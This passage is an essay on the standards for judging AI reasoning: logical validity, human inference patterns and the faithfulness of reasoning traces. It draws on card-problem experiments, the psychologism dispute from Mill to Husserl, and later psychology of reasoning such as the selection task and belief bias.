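# Should AI Reasoning Be Judged by Logic or by How People Reason?

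## Three standards for a piece of reasoning

Reasoning is the drawing of conclusions from information one already has. Logicians study which conclusions follow from which premises, while psychologists study which conclusions people actually draw, and the two often differ. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write out their reasoning too. To judge whether that reasoning is good, we could compare it with logic, with human reasoning, or with the process inside the model that produced the answer, since the written reasoning may not match that process. These comparisons lead to the same judgment on most everyday questions, but to different judgments on the following puzzle.

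### The card problem

Some people are playing cards. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or else John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

It does not. To see why, look for a deal of the cards that makes both premises true and leaves Mary without an ace:

1. Give John a queen, and give a fourth player, Pat, a jack. The second half of the "either … or else" sentence is now true, and one true half is enough to make the whole sentence true.
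2. Give Sally a king. The other premise is now true as well.
3. Give Mary a seven and nothing else. Neither premise rules this out.

Both premises hold in this deal and Mary has no ace, so the premises do not guarantee that she has one. Both premises also hold if "or else" means one or the other but not both. Without an ace in Mary's hand, the first half of the sentence is false, so only the second half is true.

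Most people get this wrong. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives "not necessarily" as the correct answer and reports that 60% of respondents say Mary has an ace. That figure comes from earlier data on human reasoners; the paper's own experiments are on language models. The mistake is tempting because Sally's king matches the king in the first half of the sentence, so people focus on that half and conclude that Mary has the ace mentioned there.

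People make more errors on simpler versions of the problem. Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015), in *Illusory inferences*, told 120 online workers that a hand held an ace and a queen, or else a king and a ten, and then that it held a king. They asked what, if anything, followed. On four such problems, between 90% and 94% of participants wrote down the invalid conclusion, here that the hand held a ten. (A hand with an ace, a queen and a king but no ten makes both premises true.) Carelessness or confusion about the word "or" can't fully explain these errors, because only 13% or 14% of the same people wrote anything invalid on control problems, where the second premise ruled a card out instead of in. Another 120 people saw the premises in reverse order, and their error rate on the four problems fell to between 81% and 84%. The researchers had predicted this drop from a theory that people treat the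 first premise as a question and the second as its answer.

The effect also occurs in problems that don't involve cards. In another of their experiments, the premises were that every boy or every girl is coming to the party, and that John is coming. Participants accepted conclusions like "Bill is coming" around 82% of the time. This conclusion doesn't follow, because all the girls might be coming and John might be the only boy.

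The best answer to the card problem depends on what the model is being used for. In a logic exam, it is "not necessarily". A psychologist who wants the model to stand in for survey participants needs it to answer "yes" about six times in ten. A host who hears that every boy or every girl is coming, and then that John is, would be sensible to buy enough cake for Bill. Telling the host only that nothing follows about Bill would be logically correct but of little help. A separate concern is how the model reaches its answer. It might print "not necessarily" because it found the deal with John's queen, or because that phrase tends to come after puzzles that end in "does it follow".

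These worries correspond to separate questions. What follows from the premises? What do people infer from them? What process produced this particular answer?

### What follows

An argument is *valid* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, whatever anyone believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives this example: Ann is either in the museum or at the concert, she is not in the museum, and so she is at the concert. The argument is valid because of its form, so it would still be valid with a pub and a library in place of the museum and the concert. The card argument has the form "A and K, or else Q and J; K; therefore A", and the deal above shows that this form does not guarantee its conclusion.

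A valid argument can have a false premise and a false conclusion, as in "all fish can fly; trout are fish; so trout can fly". An argument is *sound* when it is valid and its premises are true, as in "all fish have gills; trout are fish; so trout have gills".

A set of claims is *consistent* when all of them can be true together. "Ann is in the museum or at the concert", "Ann is not in the museum" and "Ann is not at the concert" are inconsistent, although any two of them could be true. An argument is valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion, so the first two claims validly imply that Ann is at the concert. Richardson and colleagues mark their language models' answers with a program that checks for this inconsistency. In the card problem, the premises are consistent with the denial of the conclusion, since John's queen, Pat's jack, Sally's king and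 Mary's seven can all be on the table at once.

Judging reasoning by the *logical standard* means asking whether its steps are valid and its claims consistent. Logicians dispute some principles of logic. For example, "it is raining and it is not raining, so the moon is made of cheese" is valid in classical logic, the textbook system, because the premise can never be true while the conclusion is false, but it is invalid in some rival systems. This dispute doesn't affect the verdict on Mary's ace, because the card argument fails in classical logic and the main rivals accept fewer arguments than classical logic does.

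People hold many beliefs only to some degree, and validity is too coarse a standard for judging these. *Probability* here means a degree of belief, a number from 0 to 1. Someone exactly as confident of rain as of drawing a red ball from a bag with seven red balls in ten has a degree of belief of 0.7 in rain. *Coherence* is agreement among a reasoner's own beliefs or probabilities. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) describes a woman who is a mathematical genius and an athletic lover of the outdoors. People may rate it more likely that she is a computer scientist and an active climber than that she is an active climber. It can't be more likely, because every computer scientist who climbs is a climber, so these ratings are incoherent. Coherence is a limited standard, since a person can be perfectly coherent and wrong about nearly everything.

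Probabilities also bring out something that "does it follow?" hides. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that exactly one half of the sentence about Mary and John is true and that each half starts with a probability of 1/2. Suppose also that Sally has a king with probability 1/2 if the ace-and-king half is true (somebody other than Mary must have one, after all) and with probability 1/4 if the queen-and-jack half is true. Learning about Sally's king then raises the probability of the ace-and-king half to

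(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

Given these numbers, Mary probably has an ace, but it does not follow that she has one. A respondent's "yes" alone does not show whether they made a mistake about validity or answered the related question of whether she is likely to have an ace.

### What people infer, and what they would accept

Judging reasoning by how people reason can mean two things. One is comparing the model's answer with what people actually infer. In the card problem, most people answer "yes". Anyone can measure this version of the *human standard*, but it is rather unstable because the result depends on how the experimenter asks the question. Mascarenhas and Koralus changed the error rate by about ten percentage points just by swapping two sentences, which cannot affect what follows from them.

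The other version compares the answer with what people would accept on reflection. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica discuss a similar card problem in which the hand holds at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack, and it does hold an ace. Most participants conclude that there is a queen. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica write that a moment's reflection shows this is wrong, because a hand with an ace, a king, a jack and no queen fits the premises. Most people would probably agree once they saw that hand. But the claim about reflection is the researchers' own judgment, since their study gave problems to GPT models and did not go back to human participants to see who changed their minds.

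Philosophers call a disciplined form of such reflection *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as working back and forth between considered judgments about particular cases and the rules that seem to govern them. In the card problem, someone who first said "yes" gives up that answer after considering the deal with John's queen. With the cheese argument, the adjustment may well go the other way. Some people see what the rule that anything follows from a contradiction would let them conclude about the moon, and they reject the rule. So reflective acceptance can support the logical standard against people's first answers, but it can also depart from classical logic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a process of this kind for bringing judgments about inferences and principles of inference into accord. Whether reflective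 acceptance deserves any authority is a separate question. Another philosopher, Stephen Stich, argues that it should be rejected as a test of which ways of reasoning are good.

### What produced the answer

The remaining question requires some background on how language models are trained. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes the usual training in two stages. In the first, developers train the model on a very large body of text (web pages, textbooks, academic papers, computer code) to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*. Its training favours likely continuations, which need not be correct. *Position* points out that this holds even for excellent text. A good textbook sometimes prints a wrong answer to explain the mistake, so a base model that continues an exam question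 with a wrong answer and a note on why it is wrong has still predicted well.

The second stage is *post-training*, in which developers demonstrate or reward the answers they want. They may train the model on many instructions paired with good responses, or give it pairs of responses and adjust it so that the preferred one becomes more probable. They may also let it attempt problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. This last method trains the model to increase a number called a *reward*. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer, while a *process reward* scores the steps leading to it.

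Those steps can be scored because many models now write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought* or reasoning trace, before they answer. On the card problem, a model might list the two halves of the first premise, try out a deal without an ace in Mary's hand, and then answer "not necessarily". The trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it may be one. A trace is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness and validity are independent. A model could settle on "not necessarily" through a crude association and then write out a flawless counterexample, which would make the trace valid but unfaithful. A faithful trace could also contain invalid reasoning, such as "king matches king, so take the half with the ace", if that is how the model reached its answer.

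A crude process can give a logically correct answer. Chan and colleagues discuss a mechanism that other researchers found inside a base model. It operates on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John then gives a bottle to somebody. The mechanism identifies the names that have appeared, suppresses the one that has appeared twice, and outputs the remaining one, Mary. The same procedure could be applied to places in "Ann is in the museum or at the concert. Ann is not in the museum. So Ann is at the …" The museum appears twice, so the procedure gives "concert", which is a valid conclusion. If "not" is removed and "or" allows for both, the procedure still gives "concert", but that no longer follows. The first answer alone would not reveal that the procedure ignores "not", even though the argument's validity depends on that word. Chan and colleagues argue that a base model's valid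 and invalid conclusions can both be by-products of plausible wording.

They think correctness becomes a fair thing to measure after post-training, because developers have by then trained the model towards correct answers. That seems right about what to measure, but it leaves open how a post-trained model arrives at any given answer, right or wrong. Richardson and colleagues found that many models' mistakes match the mistakes people make, but they add that the match does not by itself imply shared internal processes. For example, a model may say that Mary has an ace for quite different reasons from the sixty per cent of people who say so.

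The choice of standard affects how models are graded, trained and compared with people. Someone who grades traces only for valid steps will give full marks to a valid proof that played no part in producing the answer. A developer who rewards final answers will strengthen whatever produces them, whether that is sound argument or a shortcut like the one used to conclude that Ann is at the concert. The claim that a model reasons better than people can also be true by one standard and false by another. For example, a model that answers "not necessarily" every time does better than most respondents on the logic of the card problem but imitates them poorly.

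## The dispute over whether logic is part of psychology, 1843–1914

If we mark most people wrong about Mary's ace, we assume that the rules of logic don't come from the way people think. Many nineteenth-century philosophers believed that they do. *Psychologism* is the view that the laws of logic are, or rest on, laws of how minds work. Philosophers in the German-speaking countries argued about it most fiercely between 1890 and 1914, and both sides found support in the same English book.

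### Mill's two accounts of logic

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described logic as a science and an art founded on that science. The science analyses the mental process of reasoning, and the art consists of rules for reasoning correctly. Mill thought the rules could be based only on a correct understanding of the mental process.

A few pages later, Mill calls logic "the science of Proof, or Evidence" and denies that it is the science of belief. He gives the example of a surgeon, who learns from observation what a violent death looks like. The logician's job is to judge whether the observations are good enough to support the surgeon's rules, regardless of how sure the surgeon feels. Elsewhere in the book, Mill explains validity in terms of truth, much as logicians do now.

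The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychologism* (2007) follows the philosopher David Godden in describing Mill's position as "fractured". This is clearest in his account of the principle of non-contradiction, which says that a claim and its denial can't both be true. Mill regarded the principle as a generalisation from experience and traced it to the fact that belief and disbelief are mental states that exclude each other. But even if a person can't believe both a claim and its denial, it doesn't follow that the two can't both be true.

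In 1865 Mill went further and wrote that the theoretical grounds of logic are "wholly borrowed from Psychology". This sounds like psychologism on any definition, but the philosopher John Skorupski suspects Mill meant only that logicians should use psychology to put their rules in a form that inquirers will find helpful. A logician could accept this advice and still think the rules would be correct whatever minds were like.

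### The German arguments for psychologism

Johann Eduard Erdmann coined the word "psychologism" in 1870 to criticise another philosopher, Friedrich Beneke. Vargas (2026) notes in *Logic, Science and Philosophy from the Husserlian Criticism of Psychologism* that the people it described seldom used it of themselves. The philosopher Martin Kusch reports in *Psychologism, History of* that critics accused more than 130 philosophers of psychologism. Practitioners of the new experimental psychology worked in philosophy departments, and the number of full professorships in philosophy that they held rose from one in 1873 to ten, out of 44, in 1913. This competition for jobs helps explain why the dispute was so heated, though it has no bearing on who was right.

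Most German-speaking philosophers agreed to call the following arguments psychologistic. People at the time disputed who held them, and the names given here are those the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers reasonable.

- Theodor Lipps and Gerardus Heymans: Psychology studies all laws of thought. Logic studies some laws of thought. So logic is part of psychology.
- Wilhelm Wundt: A discipline that prescribes what people ought to do must rest on a science that describes and explains. Logic prescribes how people ought to think. Only psychology describes and explains human thinking in the way logic needs. So logic must rest on psychology.
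- Christoph Sigwart and Wilhelm Jerusalem: Logic is the theory of judgments, concepts and inferences. These are human mental entities, and psychology studies all human mental entities. So logic is part of psychology.
- Theodor Elsenhans: The test of a logical truth is a feeling of self-evidence. This feeling is a human mental experience. So logic is about a mental experience, and is part of psychology.
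- Benno Erdmann (no longer the Erdmann who coined the word): We cannot conceive of a different logic. The limits of what we can conceive are limits of our minds. So logic is relative to the human species, whose thinking psychology studies.

Several of these arguments depend on words with two meanings. An "inference" can be the event of one person drawing a conclusion, or the step from particular premises to a particular conclusion, which any number of people can take. Psychologists study the events, but Sigwart and Jerusalem's premises don't show, without a further argument, that psychology also covers the validity of the step. Earlier German-language philosophers had drawn this distinction. Vargas describes how Bernard Bolzano wrote of "propositions in themselves", meaning what a sentence expresses whether or not anyone has ever thought it or put it into words.

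Lipps called logic a sub-discipline of psychology, but one of his own remarks seems to count against this. He wrote that psychology disregards the opposition between knowledge and error because it has to explain both in the same way. That is surely right, since a good theory of why people get the card problems wrong should also explain why they do well on the control problems. But a theory that explains right and wrong answers in the same way can't also supply the standard that makes some of them right. Lipps saw only a difference of interest here and kept his view.

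### Being true and being taken to be true

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, answered the psychologistic logicians in the foreword to his 1893 book on the laws of arithmetic. He began by distinguishing two senses of the word "law". A law can describe what is the case, as a law of physics does, or prescribe what people ought to do, as a moral law does. The phrase "law of thought" makes the two easy to confuse, because it suggests that logic governs thinking the way physics governs falling stones.

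Frege compared two versions of the law of identity. In the first, every object is identical with itself. In the second, people in 1893 find it impossible to regard an object as different from itself. Only the second mentions people or a date, and neither follows from the other. Frege called the first a law of *being true* and the second a law of *being taken to be true*. Psychologists can discover laws about what people take to be true, and under what conditions, but in Frege's view these laws leave open whether people are right.

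According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frege considered logical laws to be first of all descriptive, because they state what is true. They also have prescriptive consequences, since anyone who wants to reach the truth ought to think in accordance with them, and he said the same of the laws of geometry and physics. He was therefore contrasting two kinds of description, one of truth and one of human opinion, and not, as some readers think, separating logic from psychology as what ought to be from what is. Later philosophers questioned whether logic yields rules for belief so easily.

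Prescriptions for reasoning can come from truth or from opinion, and Frege objected mainly to those that come from opinion. He compared them to advice on how to dress fashionably, which tells people how to match the present average and goes out of date when the average changes.

Mascarenhas and Koralus's card experiments illustrate this objection. Most participants inferred from the king in the hand that there was also a ten. If that habit were made a rule, the majority would be reasoning perfectly and the few who held back would be making a mistake. Yet a hand with no ten can still fit both premises. Anyone who wants to know whether the habit is a good one has to check the possible hands, and surveying more people won't help. A defender of psychologism might propose copying only careful reasoners, or only what people accept after reflection. This would give better rules, but picking out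 the careful reasoners already requires some idea of what it is to get the answer right.

Frege accepted that truth doesn't depend even on universal agreement, so something could be true even if everyone took it to be false. Logicians justify a logical law by deriving it from other logical laws, and Frege admitted that the most basic laws can't be justified this way. He could explain why human habits don't justify them either, but his view left him with no other justification to offer.

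### Husserl's objections and the replies

Frege's arguments received little attention in Germany at the time. The most widely discussed text was the *Prolegomena* (1900) by Edmund Husserl, who founded the philosophical movement of phenomenology. Some earlier critics had complained that psychologism is circular, since psychologists must themselves reason logically. Husserl rejected this complaint, arguing that psychologists only have to follow the rules of logic, not use them as premises of their theories. His own objections, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs them, start from what logic would be like if psychologism were true.

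One of Husserl's arguments against basing logic on psychology was that psychological laws are vague, so rules that rested on them would be vague too, yet some logical rules are exact. Moritz Schlick replied in 1910 that one could just as well run this argument backwards. Judgments and inferences come from psychological processes, and the rules of logic are exact, so psychology must contain some exact laws. Schlick's reply seems stronger, because Husserl can block it only by assuming that the exact laws of logic aren't psychological, which is what he set out to prove.

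Husserl also argued that psychological laws are only probable and need support from experience, whereas people know the laws of logic *a priori*, without checking them against experience. Heymans answered that the most anyone could yet say about the principle of non-contradiction was that probably all human beings reject contradictions. He thought we feel surer of this than of other psychological laws because we test it in our own thinking every hour. That would explain well why we are confident that people reject contradictions. But the principle is that contradictory claims can't both be true, and these tests are evidence only about how people think. Frege's distinction supports Husserl better here than Husserl's own appeal to certainty does.

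Husserl also objected that laws about minds would have to mention minds, and the laws of logic don't. Jack Meiland gave a good reply in 1976. The laws of planetary motion don't mention gravity, yet they are true because of gravity. The laws of logic might likewise be true because of human nature without mentioning it, so Husserl's objection doesn't refute psychologism. But the psychologistic logician still has to explain how the laws of logic depend on human nature. If gravity were weaker, the planets would move differently. It is much harder to say how a change in human nature would stop a hand with no ten from fitting the premises about the cards.

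Heymans thought that the laws of the syllogism (arguments such as "all fish have gills; trout are fish; so trout have gills") were laws by which human minds work. Husserl objected that no one could then break these laws, yet people plainly do when they accept *fallacies*, meaning invalid arguments that people find convincing. Heymans denied that people break them. He held that someone who draws a wrong conclusion has misunderstood a term or failed to grasp a premise clearly, and has then reasoned correctly from the misunderstanding. He added that anyone who disagrees has to produce a case that can't be explained this way.

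The low error rate on the control problems is evidence against carelessness as the explanation for errors on the card problem. But Mascarenhas and Koralus's question-and-answer theory attributes those errors at least partly to how people interpret the premises, which is roughly Heymans's explanation. So his reply is less far-fetched than it looks. Its weakness is that one can invent a misreading to explain almost any error after the fact. Unless Heymans can predict which misreadings people will make, no fallacy could count against him.

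Husserl also held that truths don't depend on anyone thinking them, so the law of gravity was true before Newton discovered it. Sigwart called this mythology. He said that only assertions and opinions can be true or false, and that these need someone to make or hold them. In his view, the planets moved as the law describes long before Newton, but no true sentence about it existed in human knowledge until Newton formulated one, and that sentence then became true of the past as well. Schlick agreed with Sigwart that only the facts are independent of us.

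Sigwart's view is defensible, but it supports psychologism less than it might seem to. Even if an argument is neither valid nor invalid until somebody thinks of it, its validity then depends on whether its premises could be true and its conclusion false, not on anything about the thinker.

Husserl had more trouble with self-evidence. He argued against Elsenhans that if one person finds a claim self-evident and another finds its denial self-evident, one of them must be wrong, so the feeling can't be what makes a claim true. Yet Husserl himself relied on self-evidence to establish that logical laws hold absolutely. Wundt complained that this was circular, because Husserl justified the laws by their self-evidence and explained self-evidence by the validity of the laws. Wundt added that if Husserl escaped the circle by appealing to immediate insight, he fell back into psychologism, because having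 an insight is a psychological process. Schlick made a similar complaint. Like Frege, Husserl had a better account of what logical laws are than of how anyone comes to know them.

In 1909 Richard Kroner raised a different objection to Husserl, who held, as Frege did, that the prescriptions of logic rest on a theory that prescribes nothing. Kroner agreed that some prescriptions work like this. "If you want to ride a horse well, you ought to sit tight" rests on a fact about riding. But he thought "a warrior ought to be courageous" doesn't rest on the statement that a good warrior is courageous, since we call courageous warriors good because warriors ought to be courageous. Kroner put "every reasoner ought to think what is true" in the same class, as a basic norm with no theory beneath it. This would overturn Husserl's account of what logic rests on, but it wouldn't make logic part of psychology,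 because Kroner based the norm on values and not on habits.

### Creatures with a different logic

Benno Erdmann's argument comes closest to the question of non-human reasoners. He thought that people could not choose another logic, or even conceive of one, and that this was a fact about people. He concluded that the laws of logic are necessary only if the thinking in question is like human thinking up to now, and he called this "hypothetical necessity". It leaves open that other beings, or our own descendants, might think by different laws.

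Frege considered two ways in which beings might reason differently from us. In the milder case, some truths that we recognise immediately take them longer, because they have to generalise from instances. This would not threaten logic, since they would still reach the same truths. In the other case, their laws of thought contradict ours and lead to opposite results. Erdmann could say only that one set of laws holds for them and another for us, but Frege said he would call this a previously unknown kind of madness.

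After the famous insult, Frege asked who is right, and his argument lies in that question. Asking it means comparing both sets of thinking habits with laws of truth that belong to neither party. A psychologistic logician who accepts the question has therefore admitted that there are logical laws beyond psychology. The alternative is to say that the two sides have no disagreement to settle, even though they draw opposite conclusions from the same premises.

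Frege also addressed Erdmann's starting point, our inability to reject the basic laws. He wrote that this inability leaves us able to suppose that some beings do reject them, but not that those beings are right. Erdmann could reply that things would look this way to a creature bound by its own logic. It's hard to see what would change either man's mind after that. Erdmann's theory predicts that a human being will have Frege's conviction, but the prediction doesn't show that the conviction is mistaken.

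Husserl tried to break the deadlock by proving that Erdmann's position is absurd. He called it *species relativism*, the view that what is true can differ from one species to another. He argued that the principle of non-contradiction is part of the meaning of "true", so the same thought can't be true for one species and false for another. Jerusalem answered in 1905 that two species with totally different constitutions would have no thoughts in common, so there would be no "same thought" to disagree about. Meiland suggested in 1977 that the relativist could treat "true" as short for "true for a species". It can be noon in London and not noon in Tokyo without contradiction, and truth might be relative in a similar way. Dagfinn Føllesdal, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objected that Husserl's refutation of relative truth assumes that truth is absolute.

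Another of Husserl's objections was stronger. We can always imagine psychological laws being different; for example, we can imagine people who never forget anything. If the laws of logic were psychological, we should be able to imagine alternatives to them too, but Erdmann's argument began from the claim that we can't. Meiland, who otherwise defended Erdmann, found a related difficulty. If our logic marks the limits of what we can think, how could Erdmann think that another logic is possible?

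Erdmann defended himself in 1907, in a footnote to the second edition of his book. He wrote that we know only from experience that we think and how we think, so we can't prove that our laws are conditions of all possible thinking. He added that the human species won't last forever, and that human thinking developed out of simpler kinds of mental life and might develop further into something that requires different norms. He saw no reason to expect this and claimed only that it was possible.

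Erdmann's reasons could all be true without making validity relative. Each shows that thinking might change, which Frege never denied. Concluding that the norms might also change requires assuming that norms follow thinking, which is the point in dispute. The footnote establishes only that nobody can guarantee that every possible thinker will find our logic compelling.

In a 1978 reply to Meiland, Remmel Nunn borrowed the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that people have a built-in language of thought, which works like the fixed table of instructions in a computer. Nunn imagined a computer designed so that it always makes a certain formal mistake, M. The computer can't detect M, because M is one of the rules it uses to check for mistakes, but we can see from outside that it might have had other rules. By analogy, Nunn argued, we can understand that our own logic might not be the only one, although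 we couldn't state the alternative.

This answers Meiland's question quite well, since it shows how someone can believe that another logic exists without being able to reason in it. It gives less support to relativism. Nunn was careful to describe M as what *we* regard as a mistake, but the story still reads most naturally as one about a machine with an error it can't find, and nothing in it makes M correct for the machine.

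### A reasoner that learned from human text

Nunn's computer got its rules from a designer. Neither Nunn nor the German philosophers wrote about a machine that learns from human writing, so applying their arguments to a language model goes beyond what they claimed. The exercise still helps separate the arguments that depend on peculiarities of human minds from those that don't.

Husserl argued that the laws of logic can't be psychological laws because they are exact and psychological laws are vague. But a language model uses arithmetic to compute a probability for each possible next token. The laws that describe how it works are about as exact as laws can be, and that doesn't make them laws of logic. As Schlick said, then, exactness doesn't separate logic from the study of how a reasoner works.

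The argument from fallacies is stronger when applied to an AI model. When a model wrongly answers that Mary must have an ace, its calculation follows the laws that govern it just as strictly as when it answers "not necessarily". If those laws were the laws of logic, the model could never make a logical mistake. Heymans might say that the model had misread "or else", but the misreading would result from the same arithmetic, so the model would still have been following its laws. Lipps was right that a science of the reasoner explains right and wrong answers in the same way, but such a science doesn't explain what makes some answers right and others wrong.

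Frege's argument about habits also still holds, and it applies almost word for word to a base model. The model's training text includes much of what people have taken to be true, along with fiction and plain mistakes. A rule of inference drawn from its answers would therefore be an indirect description of human habits. Agreement between people and a base model is weak evidence that an argument is valid, because the model learned from what people wrote.

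Sigwart and Jerusalem's argument for psychologism relies on the premise that inferences are only human mental entities, which is false if a language model can infer at all. One could repair the premise by adding the inferences of machines, but the same reasoning would then make logic a part of computer engineering too. Husserl had made a similar objection using arithmetic. People add in their heads, but no one concludes from this that sums are a topic in psychology. Nor does anyone think sums are a topic in electronics because pocket calculators can add.

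Erdmann's position is harder to apply to language models. He and Frege imagined beings that had nothing to do with us, which allowed Jerusalem to say that those beings would share none of our thoughts. A language model learns to use "or" and "not" from human sentences, and people read its answers in the ordinary senses of those words. So when its answer to the card problem differs from ours, both are at least answers to the same question. Someone might still deny that the model has thoughts, or hold that anything that broke the laws of logic badly enough wouldn't be thinking at all, but these objections differ from Erdmann's.

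A model is also less trapped than Nunn's computer, because developers can retrain it and can check its conclusions with a separate program, as Richardson and colleagues did. We should worry more about a mistake that everyone makes. If M appeared throughout human writing, a model would probably learn it, and the people who wrote the checking program would have built it in. Frege would still say that there was a mistake, though he could offer no way of finding it. Erdmann would say that there was none, at least for thinkers like us. No test of the model could settle their disagreement. The card problem doesn't raise this difficulty, because most people can see what is wrong once someone shows them the right hand of cards.

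### Logic as a model of human reasoning

The First World War stopped the German dispute before either side had won. According to Kusch, attacks on colleagues came to seem improper, and the two camps took on different wartime roles, with psychologists training and testing soldiers and philosophers celebrating the German "genius of war". Frege's and Husserl's view then prevailed in Western philosophy for much of the twentieth century.

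Psychologism has since come back in a weaker form. Rudnicki and Łukowski (2024), in *What Should the Logic Formalizing Human Cognition Look Like?*, treat it as one way of applying logic, with no claim about what logic is. A logician writes down a formal system, uses it to predict which conclusions people will draw, and changes the system if the predictions fail. They trace the idea to Elliott Sober, who argued in 1978 that a psychological theory of thinking must specify a set of inference rules and claim that minds actually use them. They also quote Johan van Benthem's description of a logician who sends a new system to a conference and then telephones the psychologist next door to suggest an experiment.

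Classical logic would be a poor choice for a logic of human reasoning. It counts "If Poland is an apple, then apples are a fruit" as true, because an "if" sentence is false in classical logic only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Rudnicki and Łukowski write that people reject such sentences even after thinking about them for a while. They propose that a logic of human reasoning should be sensitive to context and to what the sentences are about, and allow for probabilities or degrees of truth. Some of the evidence can come from experiments. In an earlier experiment, they recorded brain activity while people read true, false and paradoxical sentences, and concluded that people seem to take "This sentence is false" as simply false.

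Frege could have accepted nearly all of this as a study of what people take to be true. Rudnicki and Łukowski come close to saying so. They endorse Francis Jeffry Pelletier and colleagues' observation that evolution can't distinguish what must be so from what has merely always been so, since both put the same pressure on our ancestors. The make-up of the human mind can therefore support only statements that begin "It appears to humans that …".

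They go further and argue that classical logic also fails as a standard of *rational* behaviour. They say an organism that reasoned by it would waste so much time on useless inferences that it would face extinction. That is a good reason not to draw every conclusion that follows from one's beliefs, but it doesn't show that any of those conclusions fails to follow.

The modest version of their programme can be tested on the card problems. A logic of human reasoning should predict both the popular wrong answer and the drop in errors when the premises are swapped. Classical logic predicts neither, because the conclusion is invalid in classical logic and the order of the premises does not affect validity.

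## Experiments on human reasoning and the quarrel over its standard, 1966–2011

A logician who wants to predict human inferences needs to know what people infer, and experimental psychologists had been collecting such evidence for decades. They usually judged people's answers by the standard of logic. By the early 1980s, some philosophers were asking whether psychologists were justified in using that standard.

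### The selection task

In 1966 the English psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle known as the *selection task*. In a typical version, four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show E, C, 5 and 4. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this claim is true of the four cards: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an odd number on the other.

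Only a vowel with an even number behind it would make the claim false, so you need to turn over any card that might have both:

- E: turn it over, because the number on the back may be even.
- C: leave it, because the claim is only about cards with vowels.
- 5: leave it, because an odd number can go with any letter.
- 4: turn it over, because the letter on the back may be a vowel.

*Reason and Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Faucher, 1999) reports that most people correctly choose E, but many also choose 5 and a majority fail to choose 4. Very few get the whole answer right. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes a similar task on which five of 128 university students (about 4%) succeeded.

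In that task, half of each card was covered, and the claim was that every card with a circle on the left also had a circle on the right. Some students asked to see only the card with a visible circle on the left. Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird had these students uncover that card and a second one, whose visible right half was blank. Both had a circle on the covered half, so the second card made the claim false. Many students agreed that it did, but still insisted that they had only needed to see the first card.

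People do far better with some familiar rules. Stich reports that 22 of 24 people solved a version about envelopes, with the rule that a sealed envelope must have a 5d (five old pence) stamp. They had to check the sealed envelope and the one with a different stamp, which correspond to E and 4. People also tend to do well when they imagine enforcing a social rule, such as a minimum drinking age. They check the beer drinker's age and the sixteen-year-old's glass.

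The familiar versions have the same logical form as the one with letters and numbers, so people's success can't come from applying a single rule for "if" to every subject. But the task also differs slightly. Someone enforcing the drinking age takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while someone looking at E and 4 has to work out what would make a claim false. Some evolutionary psychologists think we have a special mental mechanism for detecting cheats. Samuels and colleagues call this explanation controversial and can find no obvious feature that separates the easy versions from the hard ones.

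### Validity and belief

Familiar content can also mislead people. In a *content effect*, which psychologists of reasoning usually call belief bias, people judge an argument's validity by how believable its content is. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, measured it by giving 24 students four short passages in the style of newspaper articles. The students had to assume that everything in a passage was true and say whether a conclusion necessarily followed. Here are the arguments about cigarettes, with the percentage of students who accepted each type of argument across all four topics.

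| Argument | Valid? | Believable conclusion? | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Yes | Yes | 92% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | Yes | No | 46% |
| No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No | Yes | 92% |
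| No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. So some cigarettes are not addictive. | No | No | 8% |

The argument in the third row is invalid because its premises would be true and its conclusion false if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions just as often as valid ones. They paid some attention to validity when the conclusion was unbelievable, accepting 46% of the valid arguments and only 8% of the invalid ones. Overall, they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when they conflicted.

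Some psychologists had blamed such errors on people reading "all A are B" as "all B are A". Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by using only premises with "no" and "some", which mean the same when their terms are swapped. To check whether students had misunderstood the task, a later experiment told 32 other students twice to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. These students still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 6% of those with unbelievable ones.

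Some students thought aloud as they worked. On the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, students who talked through the premises before the conclusion accepted the argument as valid 54% of the time, compared with 73% for those who mentioned only the conclusion. Evans and colleagues inferred that the spoken explanations partly reflected how students had reasoned and partly rationalised answers they had reached another way.

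These students were answering a question about validity, so their knowledge of cigarettes was irrelevant, although it's usually sensible to put more trust in a conclusion that fits what one already knows. Researchers have since given both kinds of task to language models.

### Cohen's defence of human rationality

Wason concluded from errors like these that people are irrational. In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that experiments could never show this. His argument, as Stich presents it, goes roughly like this:

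1. A theory of how people ought to reason has to start from *intuitions*, meaning people's untutored judgments that a particular conclusion does or doesn't follow.
2. The theorist looks for the simplest set of principles that fits most of these judgments, and tolerates a few exceptions.
3. A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same judgments and simplify them in the same way.
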